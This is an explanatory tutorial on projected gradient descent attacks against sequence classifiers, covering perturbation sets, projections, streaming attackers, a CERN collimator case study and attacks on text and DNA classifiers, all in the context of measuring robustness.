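# Projected gradient descent attacks on sequence models: running them and measuring robustness

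## Sequence classifiers and the projected gradient attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier can score well on ordinary data and still fail when someone makes small, deliberate changes to that data, and researchers mostly use PGD to estimate how often this happens. Most work on PGD concerns images. It also applies to models that process sequences, such as sensor readings, sound or text, but there it takes more care to set up and its results are easier to misread.

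### Models that read in order

A sequence classifier reads T inputs x_1, x_2, …, x_T in order, one per time step, and outputs one label, for instance "fault" or "no fault" for a record of a machine's vibrations. The classic design, the recurrent neural network, keeps a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers that carries information about the inputs up to time step t. It computes each state from the previous state and the current input, and it computes the label from the last state. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba also keep a state but update it by a mostly linear rule.

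A model whose state is a single number is small enough to work through by hand:

h_t = tanh(0.5 · h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The model reads three inputs and outputs the positive class if h_3 is above 0, and the negative class otherwise. On the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) the states are:

- h_1 = tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197
- h_2 = tanh(0.5 · 0.197 + 0.1) ≈ 0.196
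- h_3 = tanh(0.5 · 0.196 + 0.1) ≈ 0.196

The output is therefore positive. Suppose that this is also the correct label.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found barely visible changes that worked for every network they studied. Adding random noise to the test data is a poor substitute for this search. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy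 to 0%.

PGD is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines these as attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers would have this knowledge, but NIST assumes it mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary. PGD itself needs somewhat less, since a copy of the trained model from which the attacker can compute gradients is enough.

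The attacker also needs a limit, because anyone free to rewrite the whole input could replace a positive case with a negative one. The change δ is an array of the same shape as the input x, and the classifier receives x + δ. The perturbation set Δ contains every δ that the attacker may use. Most commonly, Δ is defined by ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no single number in the sequence may change by more than ε, which is called the budget. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm and unit, since 0.1 volts and 0.1 standard deviations can be very different amounts.

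Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. As Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, define it, an input counts only if the classifier labels it correctly to begin with and keeps that label under every permitted δ. For N test inputs x_i with true labels y_i and a classifier c that outputs a label,

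robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ_i min over δ in Δ of 1[c(x_i + δ) = y_i]

where the bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum makes this a worst case: one harmful δ among infinitely many harmless ones is enough to turn an input's contribution from 1 to 0.

The worst case in the three-step model can be found directly. Raising any of the three inputs raises h_3, so the most damaging permitted change lowers all three by the full budget. With ε = 0.1 the input becomes (0.1, 0, 0) and h_3 ≈ 0.025, which is still positive. With ε = 0.15 it becomes (0.05, −0.05, −0.05) and h_3 ≈ −0.062, so the model misclassifies it. The input therefore counts towards robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.15.

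This shortcut seldom works for real networks. Doldo and colleagues describe checking every permitted change as computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually run an attack and count the inputs on which it finds no error. That count gives the attack-based robust accuracy, which is never lower than the true robust accuracy because an attack may miss an error that exists.

### The update rule

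PGD replaces the question "is there an error?" with an easier one: which permitted δ makes the classifier's loss large? It starts from some δ in the perturbation set and repeats one update:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)))

The symbols mean the following.

- **δ** is the current change to the input, with one entry for every number in the sequence.
- **f(x + δ)** is the classifier's output on the changed input, usually a probability for each class, and **y** is the true label.
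- **L** is the loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y.
- **∇L** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each entry of the sequence it gives the direction and the rate at which the loss changes as that entry rises. The model's weights stay fixed.
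- **sign** keeps only the direction, turning each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0.
- **α** is the step size, the distance that one update moves each entry.
- **Π** is the projection. If the update has carried δ outside the perturbation set, Π replaces it with the nearest δ inside.

With a cap on each entry, projection is just clipping: anything above ε becomes ε and anything below −ε becomes −ε. Take ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and suppose the gradient for one entry stays negative. Starting from 0, that entry of δ goes to −0.04, then to −0.08, then to −0.12, which the projection pulls back to −0.1. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. (The rule climbs the loss. The word "descent" is still accurate, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

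The attack uses the sign of the gradient because this budget caps each entry of δ separately. To a first approximation, the quickest way to raise the loss is then to move every entry by the same full amount in whichever direction increases the loss, however small that entry's gradient. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the attack steps along the gradient itself.

One update of this kind is an attack step, and K is the number of attack steps. Attack steps are distinct from time steps, since each one changes the whole sequence at once, from x_1 to x_T. Computing the gradient for one attack step takes a forward pass through all T time steps and a backward pass through them. Ten attack steps on the model with three time steps therefore involve thirty updates of the hidden state, plus the backward passes. The published notation can be confusing because Doldo and colleagues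 write T for the number of attack steps, and other papers use t to index successive versions of the perturbed input.

### From one step to many

The sign in the update comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. A sequence of T time steps with d numbers at each step has T·d inputs to change, although in a recurrent model the early ones may have little influence left by the end.

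This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-size step from the clean input, δ = ε · sign(∇L). On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it produced error rates of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. The single step gives the exact worst case for logistic regression. It also does so for the three-step model, because every input pushes h_3 the same way. In a network where the gradient changes direction inside the perturbation set, one long step can overshoot.

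The obvious remedy is to take several short steps. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the sign step repeatedly and clipped the result to the budget after each step. Each step moved a pixel by one intensity level out of 255. They used a rule of thumb to choose enough steps to reach the edge of the perturbation set without too much computation. For a budget of 16 levels, this gave 20 steps. Their attack always started from the clean image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caused more misclassifications than the one-step method at budgets below 48 levels.

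Projection after gradient steps predates both of these papers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked support vector machines and neural networks that detect malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013). Their algorithm took gradient steps and projected a sample back onto the boundary of the permitted region whenever it had moved further than a set distance from the original. They also noted that the permitted region depends on the application. With PDFs, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

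The name and much of the standing of PGD are due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They kept the iterated sign step but started it from a random point in the perturbation set, and could run it again from other random points (random restarts). They also placed the attack inside a min-max problem for training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

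Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the inputs the attack produces. In the conference version of the paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) credit three groups with earlier explicit versions of the formula, from 2015, but those groups had mostly approximated the inner maximisation with a single step.

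Training against PGD makes sense only if PGD comes close to solving the inner problem, which isn't guaranteed because the loss can have many separate peaks. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested this experimentally by running the attack from many random starting points around images from MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off. For five images from each set, they used 100,000 starting points per image, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the peaks lay far apart. They conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much better peaks, but admitted that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could still exist.

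Their second piece of evidence was that networks trained against PGD also withstood other attacks. The MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 attack steps from one starting point, and 94.0% against an attack with a different loss function. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

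Those two networks have held up fairly well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose results they combined input by input. Accuracy under attack was 88.50% for the MNIST network, compared with a reported 89.62%, and 44.04% for the CIFAR10 network, compared with 47.04%. On MNIST, nearly all of the damage came from the one attack that uses no gradients, so that result is weak evidence against a conjecture about first-order attacks.

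As a general claim about PGD, the conjecture has held up less well. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than ten percentage points, and one fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. They traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident. A model may therefore be "robust against PGD" only because the attack is weak. Gradients are still useful, since improved gradient attacks caused most of the losses on CIFAR10. PGD also remains a standard baseline. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet its fixed-step form typically comes within one percentage point of a combination of attacks that needs far more computation, at least for the adversarially trained models in a public collection.

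### What sequences add

All of that evidence concerns images of fixed size, and sequences bring four complications. A recurrent model applies the same weights at every time step, so the gradient for an early input passes back through those weights many times and may shrink or grow. Sequences also vary in length, and software often pads the short ones with zeros that an attacker can't alter in the real signal. Preprocessing can also make the entries depend on one another. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, faced both the padding and preprocessing problems with a convolutional classifier that helps operators at CERN align equipment in the Large Hadron Collider. Their pipeline rescales each window of sensor readings to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then pads it to 630 time steps, so a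 change to one raw reading shifts every rescaled value in its channel, while the padding must stay at exactly zero. An attack that perturbs the rescaled values freely can return an input that no permitted change to the raw signal could have produced. They therefore defined the perturbation set on the raw signal and made the preprocessing part of the model under attack. Finally, some sequences consist of symbols such as words, which can't be changed by a small amount like 0.01. For this reason, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, swapped whole words when they attacked a classifier of film reviews.

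## Choosing the permitted changes for numerical sequences

When the inputs are numbers, PGD needs a perturbation set that is quick to project onto. Several sets qualify, and the same model can look robust under one and fragile under another. The choice should therefore reflect which readings an attacker or ordinary noise could alter in the application, and by how much.

### Four sets and their projections

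Write δ_t for the change at time step t and δ_{t,i} for the i-th of its d numbers. For the familiar cap on every number, |δ_{t,i}| ≤ ε, the projection is clipping:

δ_{t,i} ← min(max(δ_{t,i}, −ε), ε)

Some readings belong together. An accelerometer gives three numbers per time step that form one vector, and a cap on each number would allow longer changes along the diagonals than along the axes. A limit on the L2 norm ‖δ_t‖₂, the ordinary Euclidean length, treats all directions alike. The projection shortens a vector that is too long and keeps its direction:

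δ_t ← δ_t · min(1, ε / ‖δ_t‖₂)

The same rescaling applied to the whole array limits the L2 norm of the entire sequence:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

Here all time steps share one budget, so the attacker can spend it evenly or save it for one brief moment.

The fourth set allows changes to at most k of the T time steps. It suits an attacker who can interfere only occasionally. The projection keeps δ_t at the k time steps where ‖δ_t‖₂ is largest and sets it to zero at the others.

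That last rule can choose the wrong time steps if the change to each value is also capped at ε. For example, let ε = 1, allow only one time step to change, and say the perturbation before projection is (3, 0) at one time step and (2, 2) at another. The first vector is longer, but clipping reduces it to (1, 0), while the second becomes (1, 1). Keeping the first leaves a squared distance of 4 + 8 = 12 from the unprojected perturbation, and keeping the second leaves 9 + 2 = 11, so the second should be kept. In general, the projection clips every time step and then keeps the k for which ‖δ_t‖² − ‖δ_t − clip(δ_t)‖² is largest. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) poses the same problem for images, where at most k pixels may change, each in all three colour channels, and every value has its own bounds.

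After the first sign step from a clean input, every entry of δ has the same magnitude, so no entries can be selected as the largest. An attack on this set should therefore step along the gradient itself.

### Comparing budgets

Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable, but simple inequalities relate them. If a sequence has n numbers and each may change by up to ε, the L2 norm of the whole change can reach ε√n. An MNIST digit fed to a model one pixel at a time is a sequence of 784 values, so a cap of 0.1 per value allows an L2 change of up to 0.1 · √784 = 2.8 over the whole sequence. If the digit is fed in as 28 rows of 28 pixels, the same cap allows an L2 change of up to about 0.53 per time step and still 2.8 overall.

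An L2 budget of 2.8 permits everything that the cap of 0.1 permits, but also many changes that the cap forbids, such as turning seven pixels from black to white (2.8² = 7.84). By contrast, an L2 budget of 0.1 comes to less than 0.004 per pixel when spread evenly.

With a cap on each value, the total change allowed grows with the sequence length T, whereas a fixed budget for the whole sequence allows less change per value as T rises. If the test set mixes short and long recordings, a whole-sequence budget of r√(T·d) limits the root-mean-square change to r for all of them. A fixed limit k on the number of changed time steps also becomes stricter relative to length as T rises, so a limit set as a fraction of T usually makes more sense.

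### Which inputs may move

In the three-step recurrent model from the previous section, with input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the budget needed to flip the label depends heavily on which inputs the attacker may change. If all three may change, a cap of about 0.114 per value is enough. The attacker needs 0.133 if only the last two may change, and 0.198 if only the last one may. An attacker who may choose any single time step also needs 0.198, because the last step is the best choice.

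If the attacker can change only the first input, the budget needed to push h_3 down to zero rises to 0.90, because x_1 must drop from 0.2 to about −0.70. The model halves its state at each time step, so a change to x_1 shrinks to a quarter of its size by h_3, and tanh shrinks it further by flattening large values.

At a budget of 0.15, then, this input counts as an error under the first set and as robust under the other single-input sets, and both results are correct. A whole-sequence L2 limit gives another threshold, about 0.174. The smallest successful change under that limit is mostly to x_3, with little to x_1. Its L2 norm is smaller than the 0.198 norm of an equal change of 0.114 to each input.

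### Valid ranges, padding and units

Many readings have a fixed range. A pixel lies between 0 and 1, and a sensor saturates at some maximum. If valid values run from a to b, each entry of δ must also keep x + δ inside that range, so the two limits combine into one interval:

max(−ε, a − x_{t,i}) ≤ δ_{t,i} ≤ min(ε, b − x_{t,i})

Padded sequences need a mask m, with m_t = 1 at real time steps and m_t = 0 at padded ones. The attack multiplies δ by m at every attack step. If it did this only at the end, it might already rely on changes to the padding, and the model's error could disappear when those changes were removed. With an L2 limit, the attack masks δ before rescaling it, because changes to the padding would otherwise count toward the limit and the rescaling would shrink the real changes more than necessary.

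Channels in different units need separate budgets ε_i, and the projection clips each channel at its own limit. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation over the training set and using a single ε is equivalent, as long as the divisor is fixed. Dividing by each window's own standard deviation is not equivalent, and the CERN study below shows the problems this causes.

Published studies don't always specify the attack budget clearly. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) compared seven architectures on weather, power, hurricane and brain-signal data. They used budgets between 0.1 and 0.3 "depending on the model" and gave no unit. They concluded that plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a variant that learns how much of its state to overwrite) seemed more vulnerable than the rest. If those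 models also received larger budgets, the comparison is weak evidence that their architectures are more vulnerable.

### Several limits at once

When each value has a cap on its change and a valid range, clipping to one limit and then the other gives the exact projection, because both limits are intervals on the same number. This no longer holds when the cap is on the L2 norm of the whole change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that rescaling to the L2 limit and clipping to the valid range, in either order, always gives a permitted change, but not necessarily the nearest one.

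Suppose a sequence has two readings, 0.9 and 0.5, the valid range is 0 to 1, and the L2 budget is 0.5. The attack's proposed change is δ = (0.6, 0.8).

- Rescaling gives (0.3, 0.4). Clipping to the valid range then gives (0.1, 0.4), which uses only 0.41 of the budget.
- Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.5), and rescaling then gives about (0.098, 0.490).
- The true projection is about (0.1, 0.490).

The second order comes much closer here, which agrees with the experimental results in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. AutoAttack's gradient attacks also use this order.

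An exact method takes little more computation, because it searches over only one number, λ ≥ 0, however long the sequence is. For a given λ, the method divides every entry by 1 + λ and clips the results to the valid range. If the result at λ = 0 meets the L2 limit, the method stops there. Otherwise, it raises λ until the L2 norm equals the limit. In the example, λ ≈ 0.63 gives the true projection.

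The effect of the projection is clearer for L1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the box* (2021) found that two earlier versions of PGD had used an approximate projection onto the L1 limit and the valid range. Every change they produced was permitted, but the approximation in effect kept the attack from reaching part of the perturbation set. Switching to the exact projection, which takes on the order of n log n operations for n values, made nearly all the attacks in the comparison stronger. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also computes a joint projection instead of alternating between separate projections, again by solving for one multiplier.

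The effect of a poor projection is therefore easy to miss. The errors that the attack finds are real, so the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but the bound is looser than necessary.

### Smooth changes and shifts in time

Shuffling the entries of δ across time leaves every norm above unchanged, even though it can turn a slow drift into a burst of noise. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) lists temporal dependence, smoothness and feasibility in the application among the constraints that matter more for sequences than for images.

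Norms treat some harmless changes, such as a delay, as large. If a sine wave of height 1 repeats every 100 time steps, delaying it by 5 steps changes some readings by 0.31. Most people would call the two recordings the same, but a cap of 0.1 on the change to each reading excludes the delayed one. The same cap allows a change that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every time step, which hardly any physical drift would produce. For a signal with sharp peaks, such as a heartbeat, a delay of even one time step may change a reading by most of the peak's height.

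One remedy is to restrict the frequencies in δ. If the only other limit is on the L2 norm of the whole sequence, projection is easy and consists of taking the Fourier transform of δ, setting the forbidden frequencies to zero, transforming back and rescaling. Clipping each value afterwards would bring some forbidden frequencies back. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2024), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes one fixed change that works on many inputs and at any time offset, built mainly from frequencies already in the original data.

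The choice of which frequencies an attack may change can affect how robust a model appears. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* reports that heart-signal classifiers became significantly more robust when attacks could not alter the 5 to 20 Hz band, which carries the sharp spike of each heartbeat. Brain-signal classifiers stayed highly sensitive to changes at very low frequencies, even under strict limits on the spectrum of the changes.

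Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, restricted changes in both time and frequency. They wanted to change a classifier's label while a second program, which highlights the readings behind a decision, kept highlighting a region the attacker chose. Ordinary sign steps work badly for this because they alter nearly every reading, which spreads the highlighting over the whole series. The attack therefore first learns a mask that is penalised for covering too much and for differing between neighbouring time steps, so it covers short connected segments. It then edits the frequencies inside those segments. The change to each value is still capped, so the permitted changes are a structured subset of those the cap alone would allow.

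Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, replaced norms with limits on how far statistical features of the series may shift. They also used polynomial transformations of the signal instead of added noise, and proved that these transformations reach valid adversarial examples that additive changes miss.

Time-warping, where parts of a signal run slightly fast or slow, has no convenient projection in terms of δ, so it is easier to let PGD search over the warp itself. The attack gives each time step a shift s_t, reads the signal at time t + s_t by interpolating between neighbouring readings, and computes the gradient with respect to the shifts. Clipping the shifts enforces a cap on |s_t|, but the attack also needs a limit on how quickly s_t changes, or the signal could run backwards.

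### Attackers who cannot see ahead

PGD works on a finished recording. Its gradient with respect to the first input depends on every later input, so the attacker in effect knows x_T before choosing δ_1. This assumption is reasonable when the attacker modifies a stored file, but much less so when they play noise into a room while someone else is speaking.

In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) formalised the restriction by letting the change at time t depend only on readings up to t minus a delay, which covers computing and emitting the change. An attacker who waits longer knows more about the recording but has less of it left to change. To get around this, they ran a conventional attack on complete recordings and trained a recurrent network to imitate the resulting changes from the part heard so far. The approach, which they tested on a system that recognises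 voice commands, relies on speech being partly predictable.

For a given perturbation set, an attacker who sees the whole sequence in advance can do anything a streaming attacker can. True robust accuracy is therefore never higher than accuracy against a streaming attacker. Accuracy measured with PGD could be higher, though, because PGD may fail to find perturbations that cause errors.

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a way to attack in real time without training a second network. They borrowed from control theory, which studies how to steer a system by adjusting its inputs. The hidden state is the system and the perturbation is the steering. The attacker picks a function V(h) that is larger the further the state h has moved from the correct class, and at each time step makes the change

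δ_t = ε · sign(Jᵀ ∇V(h))

where J is the matrix of rates at which the next state responds to the current input. The product Jᵀ∇V(h) is the direction in which the current input raises V fastest. This takes one such matrix per time step and no knowledge of later inputs. Earlier changes still count, because they have already shifted h.

In the three-step model, with V(h) = −h, the streaming rule lowers each input by ε. This is the exact worst case, so looking ahead would not strengthen the attack. If the model's weight is −0.5 instead of 0.5, a lower h_2 raises h_3, so the best attack raises x_2. The streaming rule still lowers x_2, because that reduces h_2. PGD would raise x_2, because its gradient is propagated back from the final label.

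Deka and colleagues noticed this greediness and compared their rule with an optimal control solution that used the entire signal. They tested both on a small GRU that sorts sine waves by period. With a cap of 0.15, both attacks on one randomly generated wave produced the wrong class with more than 94% confidence, and the streaming rule disrupted the model sooner. One wave on a network with two hidden units is weak evidence that foresight matters little in general.

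Even this restricted attacker did a lot of damage in their larger tests. A recurrent network that read MNIST digits row by row had 96% clean accuracy on 10,000 images. This fell to 61.34% with a cap of 0.05 per pixel, 29.76% with 0.1 and 12.83% with 0.2. On a GRU that recognises human activities from nine motion-sensor channels, the attack's success varied greatly by class. Among 300 signals that the model had classified correctly, the attack changed the predicted label for every sitting and standing signal, but for only 21% of the lying-down signals.

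Other streaming attacks use PGD itself as a component. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) considers models that classify the last few inputs at each time step. The attacker runs PGD on only the newest input, because the earlier ones are already fixed, and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. If the attacker finds no such change within the budget, it leaves that input alone. *INTARG* (2026), which covers forecasting, also limits the fraction of time steps that the attacker may change. The attacker chooses time steps when the forecaster is confident.

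### Preprocessing and the CERN crystal-collimator study

Fink and colleagues at CERN combined many of these choices in an April 2026 study of a system in actual use. Crystal collimators are bent crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider and into an absorber. This works only at a precise angle, which operators find by rotating the crystal while two monitors record radiation, one near the crystal and one near the absorber. A convolutional network classifies each window of this two-channel signal as "channeling" (the crystal is steering the beam as intended), "partial well" (a weaker effect at the wrong angle) or "no channeling". According to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, the model has detected channeling in operation with lead-ion beams.

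The software rescales each channel of a window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an attack on the rescaled values can return inputs that rescaling could never produce. Fink and colleagues prove that, for any window whose channels are not constant, such inputs exist within ε of the true rescaled input, however small ε is. They show this by changing one rescaled value by less than ε. The channel's mean is then no longer 0, but rescaling always produces a mean of 0.

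For example, a window with the raw readings 1, 2 and 3 rescales to about (−1.225, 0, 1.225). Adding 0.1 to the last rescaled value gives a mean of 0.033, which is impossible for a rescaled window. Adding 0.1 to the last raw reading instead changes all three rescaled values, giving (−1.205, −0.039, 1.244). Nearly every point in the set is impossible, because a real input must have a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 1 in each channel. Repairing an impossible input afterwards, by rescaling it again or zeroing the padding, may remove the error that the attack found.

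The perturbation set also had to reflect how the monitors behave. Each one has its own electronic noise, but both respond to the same beam, so much of their variation is shared. The study therefore writes the change to channel c at time step t as

δ_{t,c} = σ_c · (0.10 · u_t + 0.02 · v_{t,c})

where every u and v lies between −1 and 1, and σ_c is the standard deviation of that channel in the clean window. The term with u is common to both channels, and the term with v is separate for each. The two budgets came from measured noise in normal signals, as a conservative upper bound. One channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two can differ by at most 0.04. A plain cap of 0.12 would let them move by the full amount in opposite directions.

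Projecting onto this set directly would be awkward, so Fink and colleagues placed a differentiable wrapper in front of the network. The wrapper takes u and v as inputs, builds the changed raw signal, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, applies the padding mask and passes the result to the network. PGD then searches over u and v and projects them by clipping each to the range from −1 to 1. Standard attack software runs on the wrapped model without modification, and every change it returns is valid by construction.

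They tested the wrapper with two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART, on 296 windows, on which the network's clean accuracy was 0.939. For each attack, they recorded the robust accuracy that the tool reported in its own search space and the robust accuracy after they rebuilt each candidate and ran it through the real pipeline.

| What the attack assumed | Tool | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
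| Full wrapper | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full wrapper | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their clean values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Uniform cap, with mask and rescaling | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Uniform cap, without mask or rescaling | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

In the last row, an attack run naively on the network's input reported errors on 268 of the 296 windows, but 199 of those disappeared in the check. Someone who trusted the first count would have concluded the classifier was almost useless under small noise.

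In the ART rows with frozen statistics and open padding, the tool-reported figures are too low, as expected. They are 9 and 20 percentage points below the checked figures, although the study's text gives a range of 9 to 23. But the checked figures, 0.868 and 0.919, are higher than the 0.838 from the full wrapper with the same tool. These attacks optimized changes that don't survive the pipeline, so they found fewer real errors. Ignoring the preprocessing can therefore make a model look worse than it is in the tool-reported figure and better than it is in the checked one.

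The columns should not be compared across tools. The same wrapper gave 0.794 with Foolbox and 0.838 with ART, under reportedly identical PGD settings. The difference is 13 windows, so ART must have missed at least 13 errors. Even 0.794 may be too high, because both uniform-cap attacks ended below it after the check. That shouldn't happen if the check admits only changes from the structured set and the wrapped attack finds all the errors there. The most likely explanation is that the check, which reportedly covers the padding mask and the per-channel limits, doesn't test whether the two channels move together. In that case, the uniform-cap figures apply to a larger set of changes. The alternative is that the wrapped attack missed errors that the uniform-cap attacks found.

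The study also defines robust accuracy slightly differently from usual. It counts windows whose predicted label stays the same, whether or not that label was correct.

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on inputs perturbed by PGD. Under the same budgets, robust accuracy rose from 0.794 to 0.862, and with both budgets doubled, it rose from 0.392 to 0.578. Clean accuracy went from 0.939 to 0.943, a difference of one window out of 296.

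Operators watch the predicted probabilities as the window slides along the scan, so an isolated error would look like a glitch, but a persistent one could make them miss the right angle and repeat the scan. Consecutive windows share all but one of their readings, and a reading must have the same altered value in every window that contains it, so an attacker can't choose a new δ for each window. The study enforced this by optimising a single perturbation of the raw scan to cause as many errors as possible across windows 190 to 205. On the one scan tested, the prediction changed from "channeling" to "partial well" throughout that region, and the probability curves stayed smooth. This attacker knew the whole scan in advance. A streaming attack would be harder, because once the earlier windows are fixed, the attacker can change only the newest reading.

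## Attacking text and other symbol sequences

A text classifier also takes numbers as input, but these numbers are only labels for the words in its vocabulary. For example, "good" might be 412 and "goose" 413. Adding 0.01 to 412 gives a number that matches no word, and adding 1 gives an unrelated word. PGD therefore needs a continuous substitute for words, and the choice of substitute determines what the measured accuracy means.

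### From words to vectors

The usual encoding turns word number 412 into a one-hot vector, with a 1 at position 412 and zeros everywhere else. This removes the false ordering implied by the word numbers, but *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) points out that one-hot vectors don't allow arbitrarily small changes. For example, a vector with 0.99 for "good" and 0.01 for "goose" doesn't represent any word.

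The model's first layer replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that the model learns for that word during training. Everything after this lookup is ordinary arithmetic, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding. The gradient gives the direction to move the embedding to raise the loss, but the moved embedding usually doesn't match the embedding of any word.

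The three-step recurrent model from the earlier sections can illustrate this if it reads DNA and embeds each letter as a single number: A = 0.2, C = 0.1, G = −0.3 and T = 0.4. The sequence ACC becomes the earlier input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which the model correctly labels positive. Changing only the last letter to G gives h_3 ≈ −0.199, so the model wrongly labels the sequence negative.

### The 2016 attack on film reviews

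Papernot and colleagues found a simple way back from gradients to words. Their attack goes through a review and replaces one word at a time until the label changes. For a word with embedding x_i, it picks the dictionary word z that minimises

‖sign(x_i − z) − sign(J_i)‖

where J_i is the gradient of the current class's score with respect to x_i. If the signs match in some coordinate, replacing x_i with z moves that coordinate in the direction that lowers the score. In the DNA example, the rule replaces the last C with G, the only letter with a lower value. It ignores how far the embedding moves and whether the new word means anything similar.

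The target model used an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in a memory cell and what to erase. The model had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 coordinates, and averaged the LSTM's outputs over the review before assigning a label. The attack changed the model's label for all 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words.

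The 100% success rate is less informative than the word count, because the attack had no limit on how many words it could replace. Both figures come from the training data, on which the LSTM's accuracy was 100%, compared with 78.21% on test reviews, so they don't show how many replacements an unseen review would need. One changed review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", where "Excellent" had replaced "I". A reader would still take it as negative, but would notice something was wrong.

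### Perturbing embeddings without returning to words

The most direct way to run PGD on text is to treat the embeddings as continuous inputs, like sensor readings. The attack looks up each word's embedding once, runs the usual attack steps and projections on the embeddings, and feeds the result directly into the layer after the lookup, so it never produces a text.

On ACC with a cap of 0.15, this attack reaches the same worst case as before, (0.05, −0.05, −0.05), which the model misclassifies. No letter has either of those values. The only substitutions within 0.15 are between A and C, and none of them changes the label, since even CCC gives h_3 ≈ 0.173. The attack therefore succeeds even though the model is robust to every DNA sequence within the budget. Including the harmful change from C to G would require a budget of at least 0.4, which would also admit many more points that match no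 letter.

Miyato and colleagues used a one-step version on LSTM classifiers. It moves the whole sequence of embeddings by ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss, so all words share one L2 budget. They trained on these perturbed embeddings to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They said explicitly that this training was not a defence, because a perturbed embedding maps to no word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer. A variant that needs no labels reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to about 5.9%.

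Later work has used embedding attacks to measure robustness. *SafeGenes* (2025), for instance, applied the one-step fast gradient sign method to the embeddings of a genomic model with ε = 0.01. Such a result shows how sensitive the layers after the embedding lookup are, but it doesn't show that a harmful genetic sequence exists.

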